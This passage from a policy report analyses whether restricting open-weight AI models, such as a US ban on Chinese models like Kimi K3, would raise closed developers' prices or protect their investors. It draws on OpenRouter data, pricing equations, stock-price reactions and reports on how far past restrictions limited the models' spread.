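It is also unclear whether customers avoid models because they are open. Nagle and Yue found that customers used open models 63% to 88% less than closed ones with similar prices and test scores. Zhang and colleagues in effect compared open and closed models from the same developer, and found no clear penalty for being open. These results could both be right if customers are wary of certain developers, or used to others, and don't much care whether the weights are public.

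### What OpenRouter leaves out

OpenRouter accounts for only about 1% of spending on inference. Most of its customers are software developers who want to switch models easily, and Nagle told MIT Sloan that such people are more likely than others to be willing to use open models. OpenRouter's records undercount the use of both closed and open models, because they exclude large companies' negotiated contracts, consumer subscriptions such as ChatGPT's, and open models that companies run on their own machines.

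Customers outside OpenRouter probably switch models less. Demirer and colleagues also had data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, where roughly half of the firms used a single model in a given month. Most of the rest sent over 90% of their work to one model. A bank might take much longer to respond to a price gap that leads programmers on OpenRouter to switch within weeks.

The missing contracts could also hide an effect on closed prices. If the insurer told OpenAI that it might move to K3 and got 30% off its next contract, open weights would have lowered a closed price, but the published price would stay the same and nothing would show up on OpenRouter. A developer can also respond to competition from open models by giving subscribers more use for the same monthly fee. Studies of list prices may therefore understate how much open models hold down what customers pay.

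### Do open models make closed models cheaper?

Nagle and Yue think cheap open models "likely" restrain the prices of closed models, but they don't test this. Alderson argues from economic theory that even a market with few sellers can behave competitively if customers have a cheap and credible alternative. The threat of switching may be enough, so open models could lower the prices of closed ones even if hardly anyone switched. The argument is plausible but hard to check, because few customers would switch if the threat kept closed prices low.

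The release of R1 in January 2025 comes closest to a test of whether capable open models force closed developers to cut prices. R1 undercut o1-preview by 96%, but Zhang and colleagues found no wave of price cuts. In the eight weeks from January 20, OpenRouter listed 246 paid models and recorded 17 price cuts, five of them on DeepSeek's own models and three on Meta's open ones. Prices changed less often than in the rest of the study period. They shifted slightly in the expected direction, as the models that had been most expensive relative to DeepSeek's V3 became 9% cheaper on average while the least expensive became 5% more expensive.

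Eight weeks may be too short, especially if developers respond by releasing new models instead of changing their prices. Within days of K3's release, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 on Artificial Analysis's index, and Google launched Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and efficient model. K3 deserves little credit for these launches, because strong models come out so often that some would have appeared that month anyway, and a company can't train one in a few days.

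The 71% annual fall in quality-adjusted prices doesn't show how much open-weight models lower prices either. The calculation holds a model's open or closed status constant, so the fall isn't just the result of cheap open models joining the market. But better chips, more efficient software and competition among closed developers also lower prices. In the second half of 2025, open models lost share on OpenRouter, which Demirer and colleagues attribute partly to Grok Code Fast 1, a closed model from xAI. Some downward pressure on prices would clearly remain without open weights, though nobody has measured how much.

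A better test, which none of these studies includes, would compare the launch prices of closed models. If open models hold those prices down, closed developers should charge less for abilities that an open model has recently matched than for abilities that no open model has matched, after adjusting for the cost of running each model. The test would also need data on the discounts in large contracts, which the companies keep private.

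## Would a restriction let closed developers charge more?

Closed developers could probably charge somewhat more if a restriction took away the best open models their customers might switch to. Nobody has observed such a restriction yet, and we can't tell from past prices how much open models hold closed prices down, so any estimate has to rely on economic theory. For a US ban on Chinese models, a simple calculation puts the rise in closed developers' prices at very roughly 5% to 15%. The figure depends heavily on how many closed developers compete and how strongly customers react to price. Some companies that already use Chinese models could lose much more, because they would have to replace a cheap model with a more expensive one.

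### Four restrictions compared

| Restriction | Cheap alternatives left to US buyers | Who gains | What buyers abroad pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| American developers may not publish weights | Chinese models, about three months behind the frontier | Chinese developers, and closed developers whose customers can't use Chinese models | About the same |
| Chinese models are barred in the US | American and European open models, about six months behind | Closed developers, and American open developers such as Amazon | The same or slightly less |
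| No US company may host a strong open model | Weaker hosted models, foreign hosts, and K3 for firms able to run it themselves | Closed developers and foreign hosts | Perhaps slightly more |
| All major countries restrict together | Weights already public, which fall further behind each month | Closed developers everywhere, including China | More, as in the US |

A ban on publishing American open-weight models would raise closed developers' prices the least. An insurer thinking of leaving GPT-5.6 Sol could still buy Kimi K3.1 Pro from a host, which was already better than any American open model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report very critical of Chinese models, found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative to them. But closed developers could charge more to customers who can't use Chinese models, such as some Pentagon contractors, because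 these customers' only open alternatives would be European models and ageing American ones.

If the United States barred Chinese models instead, Just Security expects open models from Mistral, Nvidia, Google and several smaller developers to stay legal. Closed developers would face weaker competition at home but not abroad, where K3 would remain on sale. They might then charge Americans more than foreigners, though a customer with a foreign office could try to buy at the foreign price.

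The US government may choose a milder policy than a ban. In November, officials were considering requiring American companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that its customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. A company that didn't mind the publicity could keep using its cheap model, so disclosure should affect prices less than a ban would.

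A rule against hosting would hurt small buyers most, because they have too little work to justify running a model themselves. Sol would cost the insurer about 3.75 cents a letter, while the chips to run K3 cost roughly $560,000 a year. Running K3 would save the insurer money only above about 15 million letters a year, not counting the cost of engineers. The rule would also stop Amazon, Microsoft and Google from hosting strong open models in other countries. Foreign hosts would have fewer competitors, and the Chinese ones are short of advanced chips, so prices abroad might rise a little. Nvidia, Microsoft and Dell sell the chips, hosting and servers that open models need, so they have a commercial reason to oppose such a rule. They signed a July letter, quoted by the Atlantic Council, which says that competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands".

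Only a restriction adopted jointly by several countries would clearly raise prices for buyers everywhere, and it would be hard to sustain because any country that left could win customers from the rest. Sellers already advertise freedom from government restrictions. Lawfare reports that after Washington's brief ban on Claude Fable 5, the Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

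### A worked example: barring Chinese models

Zhang and colleagues' equations allow a rough estimate of the effect of a US ban on Chinese models. In their theory, the outside option is an open-weight model sold at cost. According to a calculation in an appendix, this model would take 39% of the market once open models had closed much of their gap with the frontier.

A ban would push the best legal open model from about three months behind the frontier to about six. The frontier advances by 1.03 standard deviations of capability a year, so the extra three months amount to 0.26 standard deviations. With customers' sensitivity to capability at 2.74, the ratio of outside-option customers to everyone else is multiplied by e^(−2.74 × 0.26), or about 0.49. The outside option's share therefore falls from 39% to about 24%.

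The next step is to work out what closed developers would charge. The paper's pricing equation is:

markup = 1 ÷ (λ × (1 − S) + ε)

λ is price sensitivity, as before. S is one developer's own share of the whole market, including customers who chose the outside option. A developer with a larger share has fewer customers left to win by cutting its price, so it charges more. ε measures how much customers who stay cut their use when the price rises. Zhang and colleagues couldn't estimate it reliably and set it to zero, which makes the resulting markups upper bounds.

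Suppose three equal closed developers split the customers who don't take the outside option. Each has 20% of the market before the ban and 25% after it. With λ at 2, the markup rises from 63% to 67% of the price, so the price rises from about 2.7 to 3.0 times the cost of running the model, an increase of 13%. An insurer paying $10,000 a month before the ban would pay about $11,300 after it.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

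| Assumption | Price before, as a multiple of cost | Price after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 2.7 | 3.0 | 13% |
| Price sensitivity of 1.87 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 16% |
| Price sensitivity of 1.4 | 9.7 | 23.1 | 139% |
| Some customers leave as prices rise | 2.7 | 2.9 | 9% |
| Outside option starts at 19% | 3.2 | 3.5 | 10% |
| Five equal closed developers | 2.3 | 2.4 | 5% |
| Best legal open model is four months behind | 2.7 | 2.8 | 4% |

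Price sensitivity is the weakest input. Zhang and colleagues' estimates run from 0.69 to about 2, and the example uses the top of that range. At 1.4, still well inside the range, the equation gives absurd prices of nearly ten times developers' costs before the ban and 23 times afterwards. Below about 1.3 it gives no sensible price, because a developer could always earn more by charging more. A sensitivity of 1.87 gives a believable result, but that figure is based on the margins of open-weight developers. The calculation is good evidence that a ban would let closed developers charge more, but it can't reliably show how much more.

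The 13% rise also excludes the effect of some customers moving to the remaining open models as closed developers charge more. These moves bring the outside option's share back up to about 27% and give closed developers a reason to limit their price increases. Including this effect reduces the rise to about 9%.

The 39% is probably too high. It is the model's prediction, while the share that Zhang and colleagues measured in the spring of 2026 was 19%. They reached 39% by applying the narrowing of the gap between open and closed models since early 2024 to a share that already reflected it, so the figure is better read as a forecast of what would happen if the gap narrowed by that much again. The data also count a model like K3 among the paid models, not as part of the outside option. Starting from 19% gives a rise of 10%, so this problem weakens the conclusion less than uncertainty about price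 sensitivity does.

A worldwide ban on publication could raise prices more. If nobody published a better open model for a year, the same equations imply that the outside option's share would fall from 39% to under 4%, and three closed developers would charge about 41% more than at the start. But Chinese laboratories could still sell access to models they no longer published. If two of them matched the three American developers, the price would settle at about 2.6 times cost, slightly below the starting price.

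### Rivals, replacements and work sent abroad

Competition among closed developers could therefore affect prices more than the ban. Zhang and colleagues counted three developers with at least 5% of paid revenue on OpenRouter. A fourth developer of equal strength would bring the price after a ban down to 2.6 times cost, which is less than three developers would charge without a ban. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices for language models, found that a standard index of market concentration had fallen from 4,558 to 2,086, equivalent to going from about two equal sellers to about five. But real sellers are far from equal. Anthropic led OpenRouter's revenue in 106 of 116 weeks, with between a third and two thirds of the total. A leader that large could raise its price by more than the example suggests.

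The same study seems to overstate its case when it concludes that each major open release led closed competitors to cut their prices, since Zhang and colleagues found no wave of cuts after DeepSeek released R1. If open releases do lower closed developers' prices, a ban would be more costly for buyers.

American open models could also fill much of the gap. Barring K3 would give Amazon, Nvidia and start-ups such as Reflection AI more customers and a stronger reason to improve their models. If the best legal open model were four months behind the frontier instead of six, the price rise would be only 4%. A ban that covered derivatives could slow their progress, because it would remove American improvements along with the Chinese originals. Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by August. But Taboga doesn't rule out that a future open model will overtake the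 closed ones and stay cheaper. If that model were Chinese, a ban would remove the best product from the market, and closed prices could rise much further.

Some buyers would have the model run abroad. A company with an office in Toronto could have a Canadian host run K3 and send the results to New York, unless the ban also covered American companies' use of foreign hosts. This would be easier for a software company than for a hospital or a bank, which may not be allowed to send records abroad. Closed developers would therefore have more power to raise prices for customers who must use American machines than for those who can easily use foreign ones.

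The effect would also vary with the kind of work. Programmers care a great deal about capability, so an open model three months older is a much worse substitute for them. Based on Zhang and colleagues' separate estimates for different kinds of work, and the same 39% starting share, prices would rise by about 14% in programming but only 2% in trivia. The increase for reading routine claims letters would probably be in between.

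Most customers might not notice a 13% price rise. Closed developers seldom change the price of a model already on sale, so the rise would mainly affect the launch prices of new models. Quality-adjusted prices have been falling by 71% a year. If that continued, customers would still get cheaper AI each year, but about five weeks later than without the rise. The harm would be greater if weaker competition also slowed the fall in prices.

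### What users of Chinese models would lose

These figures exclude the cost to companies that have to give up a Chinese model. By Taboga's figures, a company that moved from K3 to the comparable Claude Opus 4.8 would pay about 54% more for the same set of test questions, and one that moved from GLM-5.2 to Opus would pay about five times as much. Either company might do better with Grok 4.5, a closed model that costs less than both Chinese models on the same tests, if it is good enough for the work.

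Start-ups have the most to lose because many spend much of their money on AI. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that companies such as Lindy, which moved from Claude to DeepSeek, can use the savings to buy better data or charge their own customers less. Nearly 200 American start-ups have warned that restrictions would raise their costs and strengthen the large closed vendors, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Fortune (2026) that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which everyone in the business would welcome. These buyers have an interest in low prices, but they are also well placed to know what they would use instead.

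In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues roughly estimate that the narrower gap between open and closed models gives all buyers together a benefit worth 18% of a year's spending on paid models, or 49% with a lower estimate of price sensitivity. They hold closed prices constant, so the benefit comes only from better open models. A ban on Chinese models would remove part of this benefit even if no closed developer raised its price.

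### How a rival can lower prices without winning customers

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how the threat of a rival affects prices when customers get used to one model. Suppose a start-up builds claims software on a developer's model. In the first period, that developer is the only seller. It chooses a high or low fee and decides how open to make its model. The start-up adapts the model to its product and learns to do this more cheaply next time.

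In the second period a rival offers an equally capable model at the low fee. The start-up's experience makes it cheaper to keep adapting the old model. But whatever the first developer has made public, such as tools and technical details, makes the rival's model cheaper to adopt. If both developers charge the low fee, the start-up stays with the first one when:

k × Q₁ ≥ η₁

Q₁ is how much people used the start-up's product in the first period, k is how much the start-up learned from each unit of use, and η₁ is how open the first developer made its model.

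To keep the start-up in the second period, the first developer has to charge the low fee, because the start-up would leave at the high one. The rival's presence therefore lowers the price the start-up pays, even if the start-up never switches. This supports Alderson's argument about the threat of switching.

In an extension of the model, the rival has to pay to enter the market. If entry costs too much, it stays out and the first developer charges the high fee. A ban on Chinese models would keep Moonshot out of the United States market in much the same way. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the high fee is five times the low one. With a modest amount of learning (k = 0.1), losing the rival would cut use of the start-up's product in the second period by about 70%. These numbers are illustrative, and they exaggerate what a real ban would do because the model has only one established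 seller, while a ban on K3 would leave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI competing with one another.

Xu and colleagues also show that forcing a developer to be more open can raise its price. When the start-up learns a lot from using the model, the developer may offer a low fee in the first period so that the start-up builds up experience and stays. If a law requires full openness, the rival's model becomes so easy to adopt that the start-up will leave anyway. The developer then has no reason to keep the fee low, so it charges the high fee until the start-up leaves. Society can end up worse off, though the problem may disappear if most of the start-up's experience is also useful with other models.

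### Electric cars and the dumping argument

Brookings compares a restriction to the American tariffs on Chinese electric cars but gives no figures for the comparison, so it can't show how much AI prices would rise. A rise is plausible, since both measures remove a cheap foreign product and leave domestic sellers with fewer rivals.

A ban on Chinese open models would in some ways be worse than the tariffs on Chinese electric cars. The tariffs protect American factories, but a ban on K3 would take business from the American companies that host it. Few Americans owned a Chinese electric car when the tariffs went up, whereas the House Homeland Security Committee found that companies across the economy already use Chinese open models, and having to replace them would disrupt those companies' work.

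Brookings also blames the tariffs for less innovation at home, but that warning seems to apply less to AI. On OpenRouter, a leading model faces a new rival of similar or greater ability more than once every two weeks. Some of these rivals are Chinese, but many would remain without them. An American developer that stopped improving its models because K3 was illegal would soon lose customers to other American developers.

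Supporters of restrictions can answer that Chinese developers are dumping their models, which in trade law means selling them abroad for less than their normal value, such as their price at home or their full cost. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, considers this a more serious argument than the claim that open weights lead to "AI communism", but wants the government to prove underpricing and harm to American companies. Stout also thinks the argument is nearly self-defeating, because a company that sells at a loss to drive out rivals normally needs to raise prices later to recover the money, and it is hard to see how a developer could do that after giving its weights away.

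The point about recovering losses has two weaknesses. American anti-dumping law doesn't require proof that the seller can recover its losses; that test comes from antitrust cases about predatory pricing. A laboratory could also recover its losses by keeping its next models closed, without charging for weights it had already published. Customers could keep running K3, but the typical frontier model on OpenRouter loses 96% of its share of revenue within a year, so many would soon want something newer. The House committee argues that Chinese developers have already begun to profit from their models. Moonshot's demand that large hosts sign separate agreements is consistent with that claim.

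A Chinese laboratory could charge high prices later only if its competitors had become too weak to undercut it, and there is little sign of that. Closed American developers nearly tripled their token sales on OpenRouter in the first half of 2026, and Chinese laboratories also compete with one another.

A fair price for K3 is also hard to determine. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and Moonshot charges more for access than the cheapest outside host does, so it doesn't appear to be selling access below the cost of running the model. The complaint must be that Moonshot gives away a model that was expensive to train. Amazon does the same with Ergo, and Meta did it for years with Llama. State support for Chinese laboratories might justify treating them differently, but the government would have to show how much support they received and how far it lowered their prices. A ban would not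 require that proof, and it would give closed American developers what Stout calls "a legally protected moat".

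## Would a restriction protect investor returns?

A restriction on open-weight models would probably help shareholders in closed developers and hurt many other investors in AI. The benefit to those shareholders would be limited, because a leading model loses most of its revenue share within months and rival closed developers would keep releasing better models. Some of the largest investors in closed developers also earn money from open models, and they have publicly opposed a restriction.

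### Who would gain and who would lose

Shareholders in Anthropic and OpenAI have the clearest interest in a restriction. In the earlier example of a US ban on Chinese models, higher prices and extra customers would raise a closed developer's profit from running its models by roughly 20% to 40%, before training costs. But that gain would disappear if a fourth closed developer as strong as the first three entered the market.

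Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company has $131 billion in hand and has committed to about $800 billion of computing. The cash covers roughly a sixth of that commitment, so the rest has to come from future revenue or new investors.

Cloud companies have mixed interests. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, Alphabet in Anthropic, and Amazon in both, but all three also host open models. If an insurer had to move from Kimi K3 to a closed model on the same cloud, the cloud company might lose little. A small host that sells only open models would lose the customer.

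Nvidia sells chips for running both open-weight and closed models, so it too might lose little if customers switched from K3 to Claude. It would suffer if higher prices led customers to use AI less, or if small hosts stopped buying chips and left Nvidia dependent on a few very large buyers.

The type of restriction matters most for investors in open-weight developers. A US ban on Chinese models would take American customers away from Moonshot, which in July was reportedly seeking a Hong Kong listing at a valuation of about $30 billion, on annual recurring revenue of $300 million. The ban would help Amazon's Ergo and American start-ups with open models. A ban on publishing American weights would hurt those American developers and help Moonshot.

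Companies that build products on other people's models would mostly lose from a restriction, and so would the venture funds that own them. Taboga cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and under 50 cents on DeepSeek. A start-up that sells coding help at a fixed monthly price could lose all its profit if it had to switch from DeepSeek to the American model.

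### What share prices did when R1 and K3 appeared

If strong open models greatly reduce the value of closed developers, keeping those models off the market might preserve some of that value. Taboga looked for such losses around the releases of DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's K3. The table shows price changes from the close on the first day of each window to the close on the last, sorted by the size of the fall around K3, largest first. The R1 window starts four days after the release because investors reacted late.

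| | R1, January 24–27, 2025 | K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | not available | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| SOX (semiconductor companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI futures | not available | −5.0% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Anthropic futures | not available | −1.8% |
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
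| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |

The American market as a whole fell by the same amount both times, but the biggest losers were different. In 2025 they were chip companies. DeepSeek had reported spending about $5.6 million on computing to train R1's base model, while outside estimates for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra were $79 million and $192 million. If training was that cheap, developers might need far fewer chips. Analysts later doubted DeepSeek's figures, and demand for chips kept growing. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Restricting open models to protect Nvidia's shareholders would have guarded against a loss of sales that didn't happen.

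Moonshot made no such claim about K3, and priced it much closer to its rivals. Zhipu and MiniMax, two other Chinese developers, had the heaviest losses. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open model until K3 overtook it. So investors in competing open-model developers apparently lost the most from K3's release. The White House reportedly prefers selective bans, and a ban on K3 alone might benefit Zhipu's shareholders.

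Taboga warns against treating any of these figures as the effect of a model release. Both windows were during an earnings season. The K3 window also coincided with a broader fall in the value of chip companies and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Other news could have made the falls larger or smaller, so the effect of K3 may have been smaller or larger than the falls themselves. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures are especially weak evidence. Neither company had listed its shares, so Taboga used futures contracts from cryptocurrency exchanges, where trading may be thin.

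The K3 window also closed ten days before Moonshot published the weights, so investors were reacting to a strong new Chinese model and a promise to release it. A ban on publishing the weights would still have let Moonshot sell the model through its own service, and the figures don't separate investors' reaction to the model from their reaction to the promised release.

We also can't infer much about Alphabet's stake in Anthropic from Alphabet's losses. Its shares fell 6.5% while the Anthropic futures fell only 1.8%, so investors must have been worried about something else, such as Google's own models or the war.

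A more direct test would measure how company values changed on days when a ban became more or less likely. If Anthropic's value rose and Replit's fell when Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions in July, that would suggest investors expected a restriction to move money from Replit to Anthropic. Taboga doesn't attempt this test, which would be hard because both companies were still private then.

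### What closed developers sell besides a model

Taboga attributes the different falls to some companies having more complementary assets, the things a seller has besides the model itself. If our insurer wants to process claims letters, K3's published weights aren't enough. It also needs software that feeds each letter to the model and checks the answer, tools that look up the policy, a source of current information, and enough computing power to handle a busy day, and it wants a contract that sets out who pays if customers' data leaks.

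Moonshot's pause in new subscriptions showed how much computing capacity matters. Microsoft and Google already have that capacity, and they can sell a model to millions of businesses that use their other products.

Switching also takes work. A programmer who has set up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with the right permissions and connections would have to do much of that again with another company's product. Developers also sell families of models at different prices and speeds, so a rival that matches a developer's best model hasn't necessarily matched the one a customer uses.

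Another asset is private data. Companies that serve many customers can learn from their questions and corrections. A rival could try to get some of the benefit by distillation, but Taboga points out that copying answers works badly for long tasks. If a copied model has probability ε of departing from the original's path at each step, the chance of at least one departure over T steps is:

1 − (1 − ε)^T

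If a copied model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of making at least one is about 10% over 10 steps and 63% over 100. A mistake may put the model in a situation its training never covered and from which it hasn't learned to recover. A developer can train the copy further to fix this. Taboga considers it an open question how long the data advantage will last.

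Taboga expects open-weight models to move profits around the AI industry without eliminating them, as open-source software did in the software industry. In the 1990s many software companies feared that free alternatives would destroy their profits. Some did lose business, but free web servers helped the internet grow, and companies made money from related products and services. Amazon built cloud services on open software it didn't own. Microsoft, once hostile to Linux, now supports it on its cloud.

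If customers pay for reliability, contracts and convenience, investors in companies that provide them already have some protection, which weakens the case for a restriction. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have published open models of their own, which suggests they think they can earn money by selling other things alongside a free model.

But there is little market evidence for the argument. Taboga offers it as an interpretation of two episodes, and Alibaba's shares may have fallen only slightly because AI is a small part of a huge company. The argument also applies better to some closed developers than to others. Google can lose money on models and still make money from advertising. Anthropic depends far more on selling access to models, so it is at greater risk if that business becomes less profitable before its other businesses have grown enough. Closed models' falling share of use on OpenRouter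 shows that customers switch to open models when the saving is large enough.

### Why bond yields don't show who gains

Bond markets offer more events to study. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examined 47 model releases between late 2022 and August 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. It extends work by Andrews and Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell around releases of mostly closed models.

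Björkegren measured the change in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, adjusting for the general trend and for releases that fell close together. Yields on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the falls and rises roughly cancelled out.

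The difference between open and closed releases held up in most checks. It didn't depend on any single release, and neither a model's test scores nor its country of origin explained it. The rise after open releases was less certain than the fall after closed ones, and in some checks the rise was hard to tell from the normal trend.

This has many possible explanations. Investors might expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, a possibility Björkegren mentions. Or they might expect faster growth, or a greater risk of catastrophe. Open models might lead more companies to borrow money for their own computers, which would push up interest rates. The release dates of open and closed models might also just happen to coincide with different economic news.

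Even if the releases caused the movements in government bond yields, those movements can't show who gains, because yields reflect the whole economy. They would rise in much the same way if the profits from AI went to Anthropic, to Nvidia or to thousands of insurers. Results for individual companies could show who gains, but they are too noisy to use. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around open releases than around closed ones. Over the full period, Google and Amazon shares did slightly better around open releases, and many of the estimates weren't statistically significant. The sample also leaves out Moonshot and Zhipu, and ends almost a year before K3.

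### How fast a leading model loses its revenue

Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence on the competition that investors in closed developers face. A model's weights don't wear out, so it loses revenue share mainly because customers find something they prefer. The study followed 62 frontier models on OpenRouter, each in the top tenth for capability at launch. Counting from the fourth week, to allow customers time to adopt it, the typical model lost half of its revenue share within twelve weeks and three quarters within twenty.

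Zhang and colleagues worked out where 28 models still on sale after a year had lost their share of tokens. Newer models from other developers took about four fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer models took 14%, or about a third if customers tend to stay with one developer. Price cuts on older models accounted for almost none of the loss.

These rivals include open and closed models, and the study doesn't split the four fifths between them. But closed models still earned about 96% of OpenRouter's revenue in 2025, so most of the revenue share that one closed model lost that year must have gone to another closed model.

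To estimate the pressure from open models alone, Zhang and colleagues use this formula:

yearly loss = θ × (share held by competitors) × (yearly growth in their capability)

As in the price example, θ (customers' sensitivity to capability) is 2.74 and the frontier's yearly growth is 1.03. Competitors of a single model hold about 98% of the market, so the formula gives a loss of 2.78 log points a year. (Log points measure proportional change: a loss of 1 log point leaves 37% of the original share, and a loss of 2.78 leaves 6%.)

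The outside option, which stands for open models sold at cost, accounts for 0.53 of the 2.78 log points at its measured share of 19%. If a narrower gap between open and closed models raised that share to the 39% used earlier, its part of the loss would rise to 1.09. The total would stay at 2.78, so closed models would lose value at the same rate. Closed developers would lose some customers once, as the gap narrowed. After that, open models would take more of the share that closed rivals would otherwise have taken.

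By the same reasoning, a ban that set the best legal open model back by three months would give closed developers a one-off gain in customers. If legal open models then kept improving at the old pace, each closed model would still lose its share about as fast as before.

A restriction would slow the loss only if it made open models improve more slowly. Suppose it were so effective that they stopped improving completely, everywhere in the world. With prices unchanged, Zhang and colleagues' demand equation implies that after t years a closed model keeps this fraction of its original share:

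1 ÷ (F + (1 − F) × e^(2.82t))

F is the part of the market, including the model itself, that has stopped improving. The figure 2.82 is θ times the growth of the frontier. The table shows the results.

| What stops improving | Weeks until the model loses half its share | Share left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model itself | 13 | 6% |
| The outside option too, with 19% of the market | 15 | 7% |
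| The outside option too, with 39% of the market | 18 | 10% |
| The 19% outside option and half of the paid rivals | 23 | 14% |

The last row matters because the paid rivals include many open models, such as K3. Even if half of the paid rivals had open weights and never improved again, a closed model would lose 86% of its share in a year. The extra revenue would still be worth having, because a model that keeps 14% of its share after a year earns more than twice as much at that point as one that keeps 6%. But a real restriction would be much weaker than this hypothetical one.

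Market growth also offsets part of the loss to investors from a model's falling share. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the median surviving model's revenue fell by only 8%. But OpenRouter has grown faster than OpenAI and Anthropic, and if the market had grown only as fast as those companies' total revenue, the fall would have been 67% to 78%. The loss would probably be smaller for developers that sell mainly to large companies, which switch models more slowly.

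Shareholders also own a company that keeps releasing models, and much of what it learns from one carries over to the next. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead in capability fades by 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, or about 40% to 50%. That is much slower than the loss for a single model. Releasing a good new model can protect a developer's investors far better than a government restriction on an open one.

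This is an expensive way to stay in business. A model that cost $1 billion to train would need annualised revenue of roughly $2.6 billion to $3.1 billion about a month after launch to repay that cost, assuming a 60% profit margin and revenue that grows about as fast as the large developers' has. Investors worried about such figures have reason to want fewer competitors, but most of the pressure would remain if only the open-weight competitors disappeared.

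### Are closed developers asking for protection?

After K3's launch, David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". A source close to the administration told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies propose a ban on open models every three to five months. The private lobbying that the New York Times described is consistent with both claims. These reports are worth taking seriously, but Axios's account relies on one unnamed person and doesn't say which laboratories or allies made the proposals.

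Dario Amodei denies the charge, writing in the July statement that also called for safety tests that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He conceded that stopping American businesses from using such models would protect American AI companies from competition, but called it useless against the dangers that worry Anthropic most. Attackers are unlikely to be law-abiding American businesses, and a hostile government could build a powerful model without publishing it.

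OpenAI's position is less clear. In *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026), a company spokesperson said that progress in Chinese open models was not an argument against openness, and called for a national framework to evaluate new models. The company hadn't explained how the framework would treat open ones. OpenAI's Dean Ball said that distillation couldn't explain away K3's performance. If OpenAI wanted Washington to treat K3 as stolen, his statement would weaken its case.

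Supporters of open weights have commercial interests too. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter of July 24, argues that open weights lower costs and create competition in chips, cloud services and applications as well as in models. Microsoft organised the letter, and it had 235 signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). They include the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Intel; Together AI and Fireworks AI, which host open models; Replit and Notion, which build products on models; and the start-up investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Nearly all of them would benefit from cheap models that anyone can run. According to The Decoder, many of the letter's backers also want to curb the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI.

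Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Signing takes little effort, so it doesn't prove that either company would fight a restriction. The signatures of Microsoft, Amazon and Google are more informative because all three hold stakes in closed developers and could have expected those stakes to gain from a restriction. The three companies evidently had enough other business at risk, or enough doubt about the gain, to oppose one anyway.

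Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, interpreted the government's Entity List threats in July as an effort to protect investment in American frontier models. If that was the aim, the Entity List was a poor choice, because K3 would still be legal to download and host after Moonshot was listed.

Anthropic's own proposals could do more for its shareholders than the ban it rejects. Besides safety tests, Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation. The last two would slow the improvement of Chinese models, whether or not their developers published the weights, and closed models lose revenue because their rivals improve. This doesn't show that Amodei's security concerns are insincere, since a policy can be good for both national security and Anthropic. Mandatory testing might also cost Anthropic money by delaying its releases, since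 a leading model can lose half of its revenue share in three months.

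## How far have restrictions on AI models limited their spread?

A restriction can raise prices or protect investors only if it keeps people from using the models it covers. The few restrictions tried so far have had very different results. In June 2026 an American order took a closed model out of use worldwide on the day the order arrived, while published weights have stayed available despite takedown requests, app bans and export controls. None of these measures barred ordinary companies from using published weights, the restriction that would affect prices most. In every case other things changed at the same time, so the effect of each measure is hard to isolate.

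### Copies, running, use and equivalents

Copying of the weights is the hardest thing to stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a publication restriction can prevent it only before release, because motivated people can still get a published model if someone has stored it or posted it elsewhere.

The ability to run the weights spreads more slowly than the weights themselves, at least for large models. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for Kimi K3, so an insurer without them couldn't use the 1.56-terabyte file. Chip controls and bans on hosting limit this ability even when copies of the weights are widespread. They have much less effect on small models, such as the six smaller versions DeepSeek published alongside R1.

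Companies' use of open-weight models depends on law and reputation as well as hardware. Purchasing bans, supply-chain rules and official warnings can reduce that use, even if every employee could download a model at home.

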